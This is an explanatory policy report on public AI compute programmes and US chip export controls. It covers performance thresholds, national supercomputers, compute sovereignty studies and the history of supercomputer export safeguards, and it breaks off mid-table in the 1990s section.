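# Public supercomputing and chip export controls: can national compute access programmes govern AI?

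## What are public compute programmes, and what do chip export controls restrict?

In a public compute programme, a government owns, funds or subsidises computing power and allots it to users, usually university researchers, start-ups and public bodies. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Both policies involve AI chips, which are processors for training or running AI models, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Many governments buy AI chips, or pay for time on them, so that more people can use them. The United States also restricts who abroad may have them.

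States have long paid for computing in fields such as weather forecasting and climate research, and public bodies procured or built many of the first supercomputers, according to *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource and the pilot of the United States' National AI Research Resource are newer schemes set up for AI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European Union's supercomputing body, has added AI to an older programme.

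The American controls on AI chips date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most American export controls, revised them a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as restricting China's access to technology that would modernise its military. The agency is most concerned about uses in weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance.

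### Why AI takes so many chips, and why so few firms make them

Developers make most current AI models by training, in which a program processes a very large body of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do in parallel. More computing power, or "compute", has reliably produced better models, so developers have spent more on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, reports that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and had grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Over the same period, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years,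 a gain of roughly 37 to 90 times. Most of the growth therefore came from developers spending more and using more chips at once.

Running one copy of a finished model takes less computing power than training it, and may need only a few dozen chips. But a popular service runs many copies, and Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing went to running models rather than training them. To give a sense of scale, they describe an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees, however, thought that most researchers and start-ups mainly want a small cluster of chips, available on demand, with decent software and support.

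Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them and had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in figures collected by Sastry and colleagues. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chip in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. These market shares are several years old and may have shifted, but the reason for the concentration has changed less. The lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so newcomers cannot enter the market quickly and existing firms cannot quickly raise output.

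### Four ways for a state to provide compute

In the most traditional form of public compute programme, the state buys, owns and runs the machine. EuroHPC and France's national computing agency, GENCI, work this way. The government decides who gets time and on what terms, and it pays the whole cost. It or its contractor is also the customer that a chip exporter has to check.

A government can instead subsidise time on private clouds. A company owns the chips and rents them out over a network, and public money covers part of the price for users who qualify. India is the closest case in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey. It has about $600 million to subsidise chip procurement, uses market allocation, and bars resale. Under a voucher scheme, a start-up receives a credit to spend with a supplier of its choice. Several Chinese cities run such schemes, which cut the cost of computing by 40 to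 50 per cent for AI start-ups and research.

Companies can donate computing time as credits, which a programme then distributes. This saves the state money, but the donor decides how much to give, on which hardware and for how long. The Ada Lovelace Institute has no separate category for donation and classes the American pilot as a public–private partnership. Its categories are loose because most of the schemes it found are hybrids that combine private expertise with public oversight, at some risk to public control.

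Sastry and colleagues see a choice between cloud credits and publicly owned data centres. Cloud credits are quick to administer because they need no new institution, but they can strengthen the largest cloud companies, and three American firms (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the market outside China. Relying on foreign-owned data centres also exposes countries other than the United States and China to espionage, price rises and political interference. This is a fair argument for a state to build its own data centre, but it is weaker than it may look, because the state would still need chips, which mostly come from the same few suppliers and fall under American law.

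### How American law reaches a chip from Taiwan

An exporter has to determine whether the American regulations cover an item and, if they do, whether the particular shipment needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that coverage does not by itself mean that a licence requirement applies.

US export controls cover everything inside the United States and American-origin goods anywhere in the world, including goods that have changed hands several times. The controls also cover foreign products in which controlled American components exceed a set share of the value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a short list of embargoed destinations. The foreign direct product rules extend the controls to certain products with no American parts.

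These last rules matter most for AI chips. Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a server maker sells it to a university in Europe, so the chip never enters the United States. American law still covers it if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Since advanced chip factories rely on American design software and tools, few leading AI chips fall outside these rules. The advanced computing version of the rule applies to destinations worldwide, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this reach when it rewrote other parts of the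 controls in November 2026.

Whether a covered chip needs a licence depends on its "classification, destination, end user, and end use" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Classification means the item's entry on a control list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so a buyer cannot avoid the control by ordering finished servers.

A destination-based licence requirement depends on the country the chips are going to. US rules are strictest for arms-embargoed countries, which they call Country Group D:5 and which include China. An end-use control depends on what someone will do with the chips, wherever they go. The US rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, November 2026) contains both kinds. One licence requirement covers five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, and another covers data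 centres anywhere that supply large volumes of compute to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. Licence requirements can also depend on ownership. For example, a data centre in Norway with a Chinese parent company needs a licence for advanced chips even where a Norwegian-owned one does not.

To apply a country-based rule, an exporter can check the destination on the shipping documents. An end-use rule depends on what the exporter knows, so the exporter has to ask who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to run.

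An export that requires a licence can still go ahead if BIS approves it. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of approval, some case by case and some with a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumed denial for shipments of advanced chips to arms-embargoed countries and approval for most other places where it required a licence.

### Measuring a chip: TPP and the H100-equivalent

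The line between a controlled and an uncontrolled chip is mostly a number, total processing performance or TPP. The legal text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, and manufacturers' data sheets normally include that doubling already. In most cases, then, one can take the advertised operations per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length.

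An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 in entry 3A090.

Many chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the highest TPP at any bit length counts, which keeps sellers from choosing a lower figure. For example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. Some chips can also skip zeros in "sparse" data, and their makers advertise the higher speed this allows, but the legal measure uses the ordinary, dense rate. Another test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest part of 3A090 if its density is 5.92 or more. Without this test, a designer could replace one large chip with several small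 ones, each below the TPP threshold. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as gaming chips, are outside 3A090 as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

TPP also gives a rough common unit for comparing machines. Dividing a system's total TPP by 15,800 gives H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for data centres at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The comparison is rough because TPP measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory speed and the links between chips, which also affect how well a large machine trains a model. BIS has begun to add other measures. A January 2026 rule on sales to China sets ceilings on both a chip's TPP (21,000, or 1.3 H100s) and its memory bandwidth.

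### Compute as a means of governing AI

Some researchers argue that control over chips could serve wider purposes than military rivalry or support for science. Compute governance means influencing AI development by watching, allotting or restricting the computing power it needs. The fullest statement of the case is still that of Sastry and colleagues, who base it on four properties of compute:

- Detectability. Large AI systems need thousands of chips in big buildings with heavy power and cooling, which are hard to hide.
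- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- Quantifiability. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- Supply chain concentration. A handful of firms control the essential steps, so a government has few places to watch.

The paper rates compute high on all four, and rates data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models lower on most of them. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the paper acknowledges their limits. A satellite image may reveal a data centre but not what it computes, and most large data centres are not used mainly for AI. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and some dangerous specialised models may need little compute.

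Sastry and colleagues argue that the four properties could give a government three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, for example through compulsory reports from cloud companies or an international register of chips. The United States tried a version of this in October 2023, when an executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Allocation is the ability to influence which AI systems get built, who builds them and how soon, by moving compute towards some projects or countries and away from others. Enforcement is the ability to respond to rule-breaking by withdrawing compute or, more speculatively, by using chips with built-in limits or requiring several parties to consent to a training run.

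Public compute programmes mainly allocate compute. Export controls enforce a prohibition, but they also change how compute is allocated between countries. What either can achieve is much less certain than the framework may suggest. Many of the paper's mechanisms were untested proposals, some needed basic research first, and its authors disagreed about which would be desirable. Two of the paper's points apply directly to public programmes. Private industry held most AI compute, which limits what a state can steer with its own share, and controls on compute can concentrate power in whoever operates them.

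### Restricting and sharing a scarce good

Export controls narrow access to compute, while public programmes widen it. Because chips are scarce, both policies help decide who gets them. A chip running one user's work is unavailable to others, and factories are slow to expand. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues reported that even companies with budgets of billions of dollars were waiting months or years for large orders. If chips were plentiful, the two policies would have little to do with each other, since a government could refuse one buyer and supply another without affecting anyone else.

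The export rules have since begun to address chip scarcity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule with the TPP ceiling of 21,000, moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from customers in the United States, and that making the chips will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers. These conditions give American users priority, which benefits public laboratories in the United States as much as cloud companies. Public programmes in Europe and India get no comparable priority and have to compete for the remaining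 supply.

Export controls can also lead governments to provide more public compute. The Ada Lovelace Institute says China's programmes aim to build domestic capability in response to the American controls. Sastry and colleagues report the concern that the controls sped up China's efforts to develop its own chips, but also the counterargument that China was working towards independence well before October 2022.

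## How much computing power do public programmes have, and who made the chips?

Most public compute programmes outside China have between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of AI chips. The main exception is the US Department of Energy, which has announced a machine with 100,000 chips. The largest private data centres each have the computing power of several hundred thousand H100s. American companies, above all Nvidia, design nearly all the chips in both the public programmes and the private data centres, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

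### The American programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR combines time on federal supercomputers with cloud credits and other donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, and has no large machine of its own. Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits and some small businesses can apply. In September 2026 NSF reported over 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators.

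These numbers are modest for a country with thousands of universities and colleges, and so is the computing power behind them. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, estimated it at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, which they equate to roughly 5,000 H100s, though it comes to about 3,800 at the H100's ordinary 16-bit rate. They judged this too little for the country's researchers, let alone other public users. NSF has since awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead, to run a national portal, coordinate suppliers and train users. The centre's budget is for coordination and support, so the amount of computing available will still depend on what agencies and companies contribute.

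The Department of Energy has much larger plans. Its national laboratories have long run some of the world's fastest scientific computers, and since November 2025 they have been part of the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported that the mission's first supercomputer, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026 with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, gives a figure of $5 billion for the mission's start. This figure can't be treated as a hardware budget, because the mission also supports research. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. The mission's head, Darío Gil, has denied reports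 that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

Shortly before the mission began, the Department of Energy announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and Equinox 10,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would supply 230,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced two more machines at Los Alamos, both using Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform.

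### Britain, Europe, Asia and Canada

The main machine in the United Kingdom's AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 at a cost of about £225 million. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor of the H100's generation, so one GH200 counts as about one H100. Researchers can also use Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge with Intel chips. The government said in 2025 that it would expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

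EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, which pays for a network of supercomputers across Europe. The most powerful, JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s. According to Nagar and Eaves, access is free for researchers, and companies can take part if they publish their results. EuroHPC is also setting up AI Factories, which combine AI-oriented machines with help for start-ups and industry. Nagar and Eaves reported a plan for 15 factories and nine new supercomputers, enough to triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. By October 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 factories. One in Galicia, Spain, specialises in health and has a total budget of $97 million. The European Commission has also proposed AI gigafactories with around 100,000 advanced chips each, about four times as many as JUPITER has.

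India's government mostly subsidises time on machines that private companies own. In 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about $1.2 billion over five years, and by late 2025 the programme had gathered some 38,000 chips. The chips come from several designers and differ widely in computing power. Researchers, students and entrepreneurs access them through an online marketplace.

Japan's state-owned ABCI 3.0 is about the size of Isambard-AI. It opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200s, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025, South Korea's government arranged to obtain about 50,000 of the roughly 260,000 chips that Nvidia promised the country. Canada has committed up to C$2 billion, partly for public supercomputers and partly to help companies pay for computing. The University of Cape Town has a much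 smaller budget, about $4.2 million, for a shared system that it hopes will serve 300 users in its third year.

The table gives rough sizes for the machines and pools with published chip counts or speeds. It does not convert the Indian figure because the chips are too varied.

| Programme or machine | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | Mixed | 3,800–5,000 | Running; 2025 estimate |
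| Equinox, United States | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 23,000–25,000 | Announced for 2026 |
| Solstice, United States | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 230,000–250,000 | Announced in 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | Running |
| JUPITER, European Union | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | Running |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000, several designers | – | Running; late 2025 |
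| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6,300 | Running |

### How public capacity compares with private

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's large AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent, with the remainder in mixed ownership. In Epoch AI's figures, public capacity grew about 1.8 times a year, while private capacity grew 2.7 times. If those rates hold, public capacity will shrink by a third each year relative to private capacity.

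The public share is probably even lower for machines that new users can apply to. The figure covers known large machines, including those that governments built for general science, such as Summit at Oak Ridge. As a rougher comparison, the NAIRR pilot, Isambard-AI, JUPITER, ABCI 3.0 and the Indian pool together have about 80,000 H100-equivalents, counting every Indian chip as one H100. That is about 0.4 per cent of the 20.2 million sold worldwide through 2025, according to Epoch AI's notes to *Largest AI Data Center*. Solstice alone would add three times as much computing power as all five combined.

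Public bodies can also use more computing power than they own, because they can rent it. For example, Argonne National Laboratory announced that Oracle had agreed to give the Department of Energy access to Oracle's own AI computers while Argonne waits for its machines. But the company still owns a rented machine and decides who else may use it. Private ownership is also becoming more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

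The gap between the largest private and public machines is widening quickly. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio held the record for computing power in late May 2026, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, 140 times Isambard-AI and 32 times JUPITER. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, in Memphis, would reach 1.1 million in July, and it finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, when a public machine that takes two years to plan and build opens, the largest private site will be about eleven times as powerful as the largest one was when planning began.

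Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computers at the largest AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Errors of that size would hardly affect a comparison with public machines.

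### What one national machine could train

Suppose the University of Bristol gave the whole of Isambard-AI to a single training run for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. (ABCI 3.0's published peak works out at about 1,015 trillion for each H200, a chip of the same generation, so the figure is reasonable.) Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A common assumption is that they achieve 40 per cent of it. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the run would perform

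5,448 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

This would bring the model under the strictest rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on the developer. Training on Isambard-AI would exceed that threshold after about 54 days. JUPITER could reach about 7 × 10^25 operations in the full 90 days, still below the 10^26 at which the American executive order of 2023 required companies to report a training run.

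A single national machine could also have trained some well-known models. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in its technical report that the full training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Isambard-AI supplies that many chip-hours in about three weeks, and its chips are at least as fast. DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final run, which can use a great deal of computing. In South Korea, a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s in about 73 days. Isambard-AI has more than three times as many chips.

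Developers of the leading American models rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions of 90 days and 40 per cent utilisation, such a run would perform about 7.7 × 10^27 operations, about 460 times as many as Isambard-AI. Even Solstice would perform only about a tenth as many operations as that run.

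A mid-sized public machine can train a model that European law treats as potentially dangerous, but not one near the frontier. The training would occupy the whole machine for three months and use 11.8 million chip-hours that could have gone to hundreds of smaller projects. I expect few public operators would accept that.

### Territory, owner and chip vendor

Governments often justify public compute as a way to gain "sovereignty", though they mean different things by it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three levels:

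1. Territory: how much AI compute is inside the country.
2. Owner: the nationality of the companies that own the data centres.
3. Vendor: the nationality of the companies that supply the AI chips.

A country can do well on one level and badly on the next. To measure this, researchers examined nine cloud companies that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They counted each company's cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, and checked the companies' websites to see which AI chips customers could rent in each region.

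ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training models. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

The European Union looks level with the United States in the number of AI cloud regions on its territory, but not in how many its own companies own. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Even if all six European-owned regions were in the EU, foreign companies would own the other 21 of its 27. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had any domestically owned regions. The United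 States and China were the only countries in the study with domestic chip suppliers, according to Voronoi's summary, *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

The result for owners depends partly on which companies the study included. None of the nine is Indian, Japanese or Korean, so those countries could not have qualified. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute a meaningful amount, and India's public programme relies on such companies. The method also records whether a type of chip is available in a region, but not how many there are, so a region with a few hundred old chips counts as much as one with 50,000 new ones. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the same approach, notes this lack of chip counts as a limitation. The study covers only commercial clouds, so it leaves out Isambard-AI, JUPITER and every other machine that a government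 runs for itself.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

In a second, broader study, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds in 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States. They used an AI search tool to find news articles, official announcements and industry reports, then checked the entries by hand. For each project, they recorded the operator, meaning whoever ran the facility or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclosed their chips, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing power. Investment totalled $360 billion, including projects not yet built.

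American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of all investment and 56 per cent of investment in projects with a reported AI purpose. Domestic operators accounted for 11 per cent of all investment and 19 per cent of AI investment. Nearly all supercomputers were public or public–private projects, whereas most ordinary data centres were private.

Richardson and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of the world's computing the American government could try to reach through the law. They take an industry estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is on American soil, then add the American-operated share of the remaining 46 per cent:

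0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or 76 per cent.

I would put little weight on the exact number. It comes from applying a share of investment, some of it only planned, to a separate estimate of existing capacity. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment, and they probably missed many projects in China. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom. They also distinguish a legal claim from actual control, because the host country may have a competing claim and the company may resist.

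The paper reports that foreign companies operated about 53 per cent of the investment, but this is too high because it includes Chinese companies operating inside China. Excluding them lowers the share to about 49 per cent, which is still several times the share operated by domestic companies.

The finding on chips is simpler. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors used American designs.

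### What a government controls when it owns the machine

A state-owned machine such as Isambard-AI, JUPITER or ABCI 3.0 gives its government control on the first two levels. The machine is on national territory, and a public body decides who uses it, for how long and on what conditions. The government also avoids the exposure to foreign cloud companies that comes with renting.

Other kinds of programme give the state less control. In India, the state pays for time on machines that companies own, so its control over users comes from the terms of the subsidy. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", a $3.5 billion government project with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, would count as sovereign by territory because it keeps data inside the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, provides and operates it. The NAIRR pilot depends on donors for some of its capacity, although the donors are mostly American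 and so fall under the same government.

Public ownership changes very little about who supplies the chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 185 government-backed AI projects as of June 2026. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of those that involve infrastructure. The real share may well be higher, since some entries, including the Galician AI Factory, do not yet specify a chip. The alternative is usually AMD or Intel, which are also American. France's national computing agency, for example, bought a system with AMD chips from HPE, another American manufacturer, to extend its Adastra supercomputer.

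CNAS argues that a national data centre moves a country's dependence from American clouds to American hardware, and that no public compute project outside China is likely to be free of American technology soon. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026. This may be a sign of less dependence, but some of these projects may have foreign partners they have not disclosed. Domestic chip companies have so far played a limited part. The South Korean chip designer Rebellions, for instance, belonged to SK Telecom's consortium, but the consortium trained its model on Nvidia chips.

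American influence through cloud operators and through chips also takes effect at different times. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government can use a cloud operator to regulate chips already running abroad, whereas export controls mainly affect chips that buyers have not yet received. A country that owns and operates its machine removes the influence that comes through cloud operators, but remains exposed to export controls whenever it wants to expand or replace the machine.

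## How did export controls treat state supercomputers before the AI boom?

In the mid-1980s only American and Japanese companies made supercomputers, so weather services and state laboratories elsewhere had to buy from them. The same machines could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. For most of the next two decades, the United States sold some supercomputers to governments it did not fully trust, with conditions on who could use them and for what. From 2015 it largely cut off China's main state supercomputing centres instead.

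### Safeguards plans

The Western allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc and China through a committee called COCOM. The embargo covered supercomputer sales to the Soviet Union, but Soviet scientists could still use the machines in Japan or the United States. American officials decided in March 1984 to seek an agreement with Japan on such access, according to declassified papers in the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985). Japan agreed that foreign sales would carry a "no access" clause for nationals of the embargoed countries. The arrangement was secret, and by August 1985 Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications because of it.

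The United States had no such rule for its own machines, though its negotiators had told Japan that they planned to act soon. Meanwhile, NSF was putting $200 million into supercomputer centres at four universities. It wrote a ban on Chinese and Warsaw Pact citizens into the draft contracts, and the universities refused to sign, as Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* (1985) reported. NSF backed down, and two centres agreed to follow whatever policy the government later adopted. NSF dropped even that requirement for Illinois and Cornell.

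*Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985) reports that Pentagon officials argued against letting Soviet scholars use machines in America that the United States would not sell to their country. Academics replied that Soviet scientists were unlikely to reveal secret military work by running it on American computers, and could not get enough computer time for it anyway. State Department papers contain some support for both arguments. Scientists from embargoed countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours, but officials thought that monitoring would deter most military work.

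Foreign buyers had less room to refuse. To get a licence, the buyer of a supercomputer often had to sign a safeguards plan, a list of promises about how it would run the machine. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sets out 36 possible conditions, from which officials chose for each sale. (The agency later became the Bureau of Industry and Security.) At their strictest, the conditions worked as follows:

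- **Users.** Security staff at the site approved every account and could refuse anyone a password. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the machine, and nobody could run work for them. A university had to set up a group of experts from each department to review all requests.
- **Programs.** Users could write and test programs once staff had checked that the work matched the agreed purpose. Before a full-scale run, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify the program, and nobody could then change it without approval. Staff could stop a run and examine its output.
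- **Logs.** The computer recorded who used it, when and for how long, and compiled a statistical profile of each full-scale job. Staff checked the logs daily and kept them for at least a year.
- **Inspection.** An independent consultant, whom the buyer paid, audited the site every quarter. American officials or the exporter could also inspect it at short notice at least once a year.

The exporter did all the maintenance, and only its staff had access to the spare parts and the operating system's source code. If the buyer broke the rules, the United States could stop the supply of parts.

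The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives a standard plan from after 2006 and lists the forbidden work, including nuclear explosives, missiles and drones for delivering weapons of mass destruction, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear fuel plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The plan required two years of logs, but not the quarterly audits or the exporter's permanent role on site. Most commercial buyers only had to certify how they would use the machine.

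### India's Cray and the PARAM project

India wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or help India to build nuclear weapons. Talks on safeguards were deadlocked for a year. The United States demanded American operators and surprise inspections, which India said would infringe its sovereignty. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands.

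In a March 1987 letter published by the National Security Archive, President Reagan told Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the safeguards agreement was a satisfactory basis for selling India a supercomputer. The two governments still had to agree on a model. India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24, but the United States would release only the single-processor XMP-14. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and reported that India was the first developing country allowed to buy the model.

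An Indian minister told parliament that the smaller machine met India's needs and used the same processors as the larger one, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). Gandhi had been less satisfied in private, telling Reagan in a reply also held in the National Security Archive that he hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements". India signed the contract in May 1988, and the computer went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi.

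A second sale failed in December 1992, when India withdrew after a long dispute over safeguards. Cray had built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. It could not find another buyer and used the machine to test spare parts, as Auerbach (1993) reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*.

By then India had its own supercomputers. In November 1987, a month after agreeing to take the smaller Cray, the government had set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build them. C-DAC's machines, called PARAM, linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers to work in parallel. According to Auerbach, the latest PARAM in 1993 was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, and PARAMs sold for about $350,000. Buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes.

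A PARAM was harder to use than these figures suggest. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that buyers had to adapt their own programs to it. One engineer who had helped move the weather centre's forecasting program to a PARAM said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since joined Cray's parent company, and C-DAC's director disputed his account. But even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computers after the United States blocked the use of Crays for nuclear research, was planning in 1996 to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs.

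### Speed limits and country tiers in the 1990s

PARAM's design was also a problem for the export rules, which defined a supercomputer by its speed. If buyers could reach that speed by linking ordinary computers, they could easily get round a limit on single machines. Ordinary computers were also becoming much faster.

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to count any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as a supercomputer, and to consult each other before each sale to a country of concern (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*). In 1993 engineers' desktop workstations were reaching that speed. That year the Clinton administration raised the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS (Johnston, 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*).

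In January 1996 the administration dropped the word "supercomputer" from the rules and sorted every country into one of four tiers. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule briefly revived the idea of tiers for AI chips.

| Tier | Examples | Computers that needed an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | Brazil, Singapore, South Korea, Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
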